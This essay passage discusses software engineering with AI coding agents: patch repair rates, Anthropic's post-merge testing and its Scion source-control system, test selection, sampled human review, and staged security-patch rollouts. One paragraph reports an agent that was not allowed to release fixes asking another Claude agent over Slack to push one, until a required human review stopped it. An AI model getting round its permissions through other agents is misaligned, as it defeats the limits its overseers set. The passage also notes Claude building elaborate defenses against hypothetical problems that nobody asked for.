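When an agent's patch needed fixing, the same agent product wrote the fix about 70 percent of the time, and a person wrote it 27 percent of the time. This saves people work, but a person who repairs their own patch usually remembers why they wrote the code as they did, while a new session of the product may not have that information.

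Other researchers have measured how long agents' code lasts. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a 2026 survival analysis by Rahman and Shihab, which found that developers changed agents' code less often than human code, but that the changes to agents' code were more often corrections. Long survival isn't necessarily a good sign, because code can also last when nobody uses it or when developers are afraid to change it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that 22.7 percent of the agent-introduced problems flagged by static analysis were still in the latest version of the project.

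### Anthropic tests after the merge

The usual practice of testing patches before merging them becomes difficult when agents write most of them. According to Anthropic's (2026) engineering post *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, the company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. Willison's (2026) commentary of the same title reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9, so 30,000 may have been a record and not yet a typical day.

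At 30,000 changes a day, one arrives about every three seconds. If the tests took 15 minutes, about 300 other changes would arrive during each run. To keep up, the company would have to test changes in batches of about that size. If 1 percent of changes failed, only about one batch in 20 would pass.

Anthropic replaced Git, the standard system for storing code and its history, with its own system, Scion. Git normally gives each user a complete copy of the history so that they can work offline, which Anthropic's agents don't need because they are always online. The company's automated tests were also fetching the code about 25 million times a day, or more than 800 times for every merged change, even in September. *Anthropic's Scion* (Newman, 2026) quotes the company as saying that seven people built and introduced the system in five months, and that fetching the code now takes seconds instead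 of minutes. Google needed more than four years and a larger team for a similar but harder migration.

Agents reviewed Scion's own code by looking for flaws in each other's work. Anthropic found this very effective but "myopic", and engineers had to stop Claude from building elaborate defenses against hypothetical problems. People contributed most here by judging what the system needed.

According to *Who Approved This?*, the paper about Bashi AI, the company also moved its automated tests so that they run after the merge and before release. Authors and their agents no longer wait for each test run, and one run can cover many changes in the combination that customers will receive. A failed test delays a release instead of blocking hundreds of unrelated patches.

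But the main branch may now be broken at any time, so Anthropic depends on finding and reversing bad changes quickly. If 1 percent of 30,000 changes a day broke something, the company would have to trace and reverse one about every five minutes. Bisection can handle that volume, since searching two weeks of changes would take only 19 tests. Reversing a change is harder because thousands of others may have gone in by the time someone discovers the fault, and some may rely on the faulty code.

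The arrangement also depends on running the right tests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of CI jobs rose 25-fold in six months, and that the company patched its test selection service three times before finding a lasting fix. The service picks the tests that a change could affect and skips the rest. If it misses a connection between two parts of the program, it may skip the one test that would have failed. A full test run before each release would catch this, but it would take more computing time.

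People's work has moved toward deciding what the software should do. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80 percent of the merged code, while engineers direct the work, set its intent and give final approval. Anthropic reserves human code review for regulated or critical code. An engineer who reviews intent could reject the time-limit patch at once, because its stated goal is wrong. If a patch had the right goal but a subtle fault, an agent or a test would have to catch it.

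Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. By that estimate, about two thirds would still have reached the release stage or customers, so the company also needs monitoring and rollback. Its agents also test rules such as "user A can never read user B's data", which helps with faults that monitoring misses.

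Staff check the automated approvals by reviewing a sample, weighted toward riskier changes. Clinton doesn't say how large the sample is. Reviewing 1 percent of 30,000 changes a day would take 120 hours, or the full working day of 15 people, if each change took the 24 minutes that a careful reader needs for 120 lines. Whatever its size, the sample is more useful for measuring how often the agents are wrong than for stopping individual faults.

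The company also limits what each agent can do. When an alarm goes off, an agent reads the logs, finds the cause and sometimes writes a fix, but it isn't allowed to release it. After a model upgrade, this agent on its own initiative messaged another Claude agent on Slack and asked it to push the fix. A required human review stopped the change. Clinton concluded that an agent's permissions include whatever it can get other agents to do.

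### Security patches that can't wait

Staged release is slow by design, and machines still waiting for a security patch remain open to attack. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines with a serious flaw. It has patched 1 percent of them immediately, 10 percent after one day, half after two days and all of them after three. That adds up to 23,900 machine-days without the patch. If attackers break into 0.1 percent of unpatched machines each day, the delay leads to about 24 break-ins.

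Suppose the patch has a 1 percent chance of crashing every machine that receives it. Releasing it everywhere at once would then crash 100 machines on average, while staging would crash only one if the company stopped after the first group. Staging therefore prevents 99 crashes on average but allows 24 more break-ins. A break-in usually does far more harm than a crash, so the company should probably release the patch to every machine at once.

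A better option for the company is to keep the stages but shorten each from a day to an hour. The machines would then spend about 1,000 machine-days unpatched, leading to about one break-in. Staging would keep most of its benefit, because a crash like CrowdStrike's shows up within minutes. An hour is too short to reveal corrupted data or a fault in the monthly billing, so the company would still risk those. It can further reduce its exposure to break-ins by patching internet-facing machines first, or by switching off the vulnerable feature until the patch has had more testing.

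Open-source projects have less control. Once a maintainer publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and AI models make that comparison quick. Users install the new version whenever they like, and some take months. Thousands of AI-found flaws still await repair, so users who haven't updated will be exposed in this way more often. Maintainers can prepare a fix in private to keep attackers from seeing it early, but then only a few people can test it before everyone is urged to install it.
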